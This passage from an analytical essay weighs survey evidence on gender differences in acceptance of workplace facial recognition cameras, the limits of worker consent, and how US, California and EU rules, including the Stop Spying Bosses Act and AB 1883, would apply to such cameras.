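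Chance is another possible explanation, and it is a bigger problem for the older result. The gap Stark and colleagues found rests on perhaps 260 people, and the true gap could be much smaller, while the gaps Pew found in 2022 are modest but precisely measured. Pew's survey is therefore better evidence on who opposes facial recognition at work, though Pew did not ask about cameras meant to catch a thief.

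## What the study can contribute to workplace rules

Stark and colleagues also made an argument about power at work that does not depend on the size of the gender gap. As Royer summarizes it, employers closely watch workers in some low-paid fields where women and minority workers hold a large share of the jobs. The managers who control the cameras are more often men. Monitoring can therefore put women under more scrutiny, possibly from the men who harass them, without better protecting them from harassment or assault.

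The survey could not test the argument about power and harm, because Pew did not ask respondents about their jobs, their managers or harassment. Other evidence supports some parts of that argument much better than others.

### Testing the argument about power

Sum, Shi and Fox (2024), in *It's Always a Losing Game*, agree that monitoring falls harder on women and minority workers, because they more often have low-wage jobs and face biases that expose them to invasive monitoring. But the paper takes this claim from earlier research and does not test it. Some of the most intense monitoring is in jobs that many men do. ITIF describes cameras that check mining truck drivers' eyes for signs of sleep. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 1883* (2026), describes Amazon's warehouses as perhaps the most extreme case. Workers there say that 30 minutes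 "off task" in a day, including trips to the bathroom, can bring a written warning, and 120 minutes can get them fired. So employers do monitor some low-paid jobs that women mostly do, but this does not show that monitoring falls mainly on women.

The Amazon example also shows that monitoring can affect women differently even when there is no camera or male manager. A limit on time off task would be harder on a pregnant worker who needs the bathroom often, regardless of who reviews the figures.

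Most American managers are men, but women run most childcare centers and hold most management jobs in health care, so the claim about male managers is weakest in two of the fields that Stark and colleagues name as heavily monitored. Vitak and Zimmer's survey is also modest evidence against the argument. Men were more concerned than women about data going to a direct supervisor, but most of the data in the survey's scenarios was nothing like camera footage.

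Stark and colleagues wrote that the cameras would be "controlled by precisely those likely to be the harassers." This goes too far, because most male managers do not harass anyone, and colleagues and customers can be harassers too. A weaker claim would be enough. A manager who does harass someone gains a new way to watch her and may also control the evidence, so even one such manager in a workplace is a serious problem.

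Whether cameras protect women depends largely on who can get the footage. A recording of harassment does a victim little good if her harasser decides what to keep and release. Royer reports that the authors give examples of women who came under more scrutiny without gaining protection. These examples show that this can happen, but not how often. A better test would compare harassment complaints and their outcomes in similar workplaces before and after employers installed cameras.

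### What opinion data can and cannot do

American courts often ask whether a person expected privacy and whether society would regard that expectation as reasonable. Surveys can help answer this, probably better than a judge's guess. But expectations are a poor guide if they just follow practice. As employers install more cameras, workers will expect less privacy, and a court that relied on those expectations would protect less of it. Asking what people find acceptable, as Pew did, is better, although some of Pew's respondents said "acceptable" out of resignation.

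Opinion data separated by gender can also help employers and regulators notice possible burdens that an overall figure hides. Suppose that 62% of a company's men and 46% of its women accept the cameras, as in the earlier example with an odds ratio of 0.51. If 70% of the staff are men, then 57% of all employees accept the cameras even though most of the women do not. An overall figure can also hide greater opposition among men, who objected more than women to the tracking of breaks in Pew's 2022 survey. A gap in acceptance is a reason to look for an unequal burden, but it does not prove one exists, because two groups can judge the same effects differently.

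The written comments are probably the most useful part of the 2015 survey for people drafting rules. In them, American respondents objected to performance tracking and unlimited storage, and asked who would see the footage. These concerns suggest limits on purpose, storage and access, which a law can specify. A law can also require transparency, which many Canadians wanted in the separate 2020 survey by Doberstein and colleagues.

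Surveys of acceptance cannot show that a practice causes harm, because a worker may accept a system that later gets them unfairly fired or reject one that would have done nothing to them. Evidence of harm has to come from what happens to workers. Sum and colleagues analyzed 200 Reddit posts and interviewed ten employees and managers, who described stress, lower productivity and a greater risk of discipline. Some workers fooled the software, slowed down or quit, which fits a warning by Stark and colleagues that heavy monitoring can backfire. But the researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "spy" and "micromanage," and more than a third came from the forum r/antiwork. The posts are therefore good evidence of the kinds of harm that occur but not of how common they are.

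A survey cannot settle whether majority acceptance justifies a practice. California's constitution lists privacy among people's inalienable rights, and such rights are supposed to protect people who are outvoted. The 54% of Americans who accepted the cameras could not give up privacy on behalf of the 24% who refused. Majority opposition would not prove a practice wrong either, since people can misjudge its benefits.

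### Can employees freely consent?

An employer might answer that each worker can decide for themselves. *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues, 2023) examined this idea with 15 people, including software developers, researchers and a union organizer. The participants discussed an imaginary app that would use data from a work device and a wearable sensor to report on the user's wellbeing. The app was optional, but managers encouraged its use.

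Several participants still thought workers might feel unable to refuse, for fear of disappointing a manager or losing their job. One thought that even a meeting to discuss the app would mean "outing yourself as someone with concerns." Another partly disagreed, and saw no problem if the company asked all employees instead of singling people out. With so few participants, most of them professionals, the study cannot show how many workers feel pressured. But its explanation of why they might is convincing, and the pressure is presumably greater for people who cannot easily find another job.

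Chowdhary and colleagues used five criteria for meaningful consent, which they took from Planned Parenthood: it should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. The plan in Pew's vignette fails nearly all of them:

- The company has already decided, so a worker's agreement changes nothing.
- Workers cannot withdraw, and the company can keep the recordings indefinitely.
- Nobody tells them which measures of performance the company will use.
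- They cannot agree to the search for thieves while refusing the performance tracking.

Cameras also film everyone in the room, so a company cannot easily leave out one worker who refuses. Facial recognition software would have to examine that worker's face to identify whom to ignore. Individual consent makes more sense for a face-scan lock when workers can use a badge instead. Rules for cameras in a shared office have to set limits that apply whether or not workers have agreed.

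### Which rules would cover the cameras?

Current laws and proposals differ a great deal in what they would do about the plan in Pew's vignette:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it restricts | The cameras in the vignette | Gendered effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Spying Bosses Act (House text) | Pending in Congress | Purpose, amount of data, storage | Allowed only under strict conditions | Protects lactation spaces |
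| California's AB 1221 | Died in February 2026 | Facial recognition, storage, use in discipline | Banned | Protects reproductive information |
| California's AB 1883 | Signed in September 2026 | AI that infers emotion or collects neural data | Not covered | No specific protection |
| EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work | In force | AI that infers emotion, with exceptions | Not covered | No specific protection |

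Senators Ed Markey and Brian Schatz reintroduced the Stop Spying Bosses Act on June 18, 2026. LegiScan's *Stop Spying Bosses Act* (2026) lists the Senate bill as pending in committee. The companion text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop Spying Bosses Act* (2026), would apply to employers with at least 11 workers. It would allow them to collect data for listed purposes, including security, administering wages and periodic performance reviews. The collection would have to be strictly necessary for a purpose the employer has disclosed and the least invasive way to achieve it. A worker's consent is not a ground for collecting data.

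Under these rules, the company in the vignette would have to explain why lockers, or cameras without facial recognition, would not stop the thefts. It could not use security footage to measure performance or keep the footage indefinitely.

The House text directly addresses some effects on women by barring employers from collecting data about off-duty workers in places set aside for expressing breast milk. Its collection, disclosure and access rules do not mention harassment, but a few would help women who are harassed. Employers would have to disclose who has access to workers' data, and workers could obtain their own data within 30 days. A woman could then ask for footage of an incident without relying on her manager's goodwill. She would not learn who had watched it, because the bill does not require employers to disclose a record of viewings. Storage limits could also hurt her if the company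 deleted the footage before she complained, so a good rule would require employers to preserve recordings once someone reports an incident.

California's AB 1221 was more restrictive and would have banned workplace surveillance tools that incorporate FRT, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1221* (2025). The law firm Coblentz Law describes one exception, for unlocking devices or secured areas. The company in the vignette could still have installed ordinary cameras after giving 30 days' notice of their purpose, who could see the data and how long the company would keep it. It could not have relied primarily on the footage to discipline or dismiss anyone. The bill also barred employers from using surveillance tools to infer a worker's reproductive status or plans, which fits Vitak and Zimmer's finding that women worried more about health data.

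Legislators narrowed the successor, AB 1883, through a series of amendments listed in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026). The earliest version listed banned FRT with some exceptions. A later version banned only using it to make inferences about a worker in order to fire or discipline them. The final version dropped FRT altogether. It bars employers from using AI to infer emotions or to collect neural data (measurements of the nervous system), and sets a penalty of up to $500 per violation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, and according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law does not cover Pew's cameras, because they identify people and do not read their emotions.

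Newsom signed two related laws the same day. SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). It would affect the vignette's company only if software used the footage to make such decisions. AB 1331 prohibits surveillance in workplace bathrooms. The 2025 version also covered lactation spaces, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331* (2025), but the final law does not. Employers may still use surveillance tools to check when workers enter and leave a bathroom, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1331* (2026), so the law would not stop an employer from counting bathroom trips as time off task.

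The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. ITIF notes that EU guidance treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion, so employers can still use cameras that detect sleepy drivers. Like AB 1883, the ban concerns facial expression analysis and would not stop a company from identifying workers on video. Europe's general data protection law could apply to the cameras, but Sum and colleagues cite research that found gaps in its protection of workers.

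### Should the law restrict the camera or the use of its data?

In August 2026, ITIF argued that lawmakers should regulate what employers do with workers' data rather than which device collects it. The same camera can support very different practices depending on its software, so a rule about devices can miss the practices that matter. According to ITIF, factories mostly use FRT to confirm workers' identity at time clocks and secured doors. It can stop one worker from clocking in for another, and it works for people whose fingerprints can't be scanned because they have gloves on or dirty hands.

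ITIF bases its warning on Illinois, where most class actions under the state's biometrics law concerned time clocks rather than punitive uses of data. The restaurant chain White Castle faced potential damages of $17 billion over fingerprint scans before it settled for $9.4 million.

ITIF is right that banning FRT would leave much of the problem unsolved. A manager could still stare at an employee on an ordinary camera, or count how often she leaves her desk. But ITIF overstates its criticism of the Stop Spying Bosses Act. It objects that the bill regulates technologies by how much data they collect rather than by how employers use the data, but the House text does both and does not ban FRT. The bill's list of permitted purposes allows for time clocks, though an employer might struggle to show that scanning faces is the least invasive way to record hours when a badge would also work.

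The best reply to ITIF is that limits on use are hard to enforce once a company has the data. Workers can see a camera but usually cannot tell when a manager searches last month's footage for one person. An employer that never collected the footage, or has deleted it, cannot misuse it. Limits on later use also would not satisfy people who object to being filmed at all, like the focus group participant who worried about adjusting their clothing on camera.

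ITIF itself supports limiting collection to specified purposes, along with rules on storage and secondary uses, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Some of its examples also support a least-invasive test. Toyota's vendor says its system for studying assembly lines contains no facial recognition, and a safety system that Amazon uses blurs workers' faces by default. If employers can make factories safer without identifying anyone, it is reasonable to ask them to justify identifying workers.

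Stark took a much more restrictive position in the 2019 essay *Facial Recognition Is the Plutonium of AI*, arguing that the technology is dangerous by its nature, whatever its makers intend, and that governments should ban it for almost all practical purposes. One reason is that it sorts people by their physical features, which lends itself to ranking them by race. This argument does not depend on what employees find acceptable, so it would be just as strong if women and men had given identical answers in 2015. The study with Stanhaus and Anthony does not establish Stark's argument, because Pew's question cannot separate objections to the recognition software from objections to the rest of the plan.
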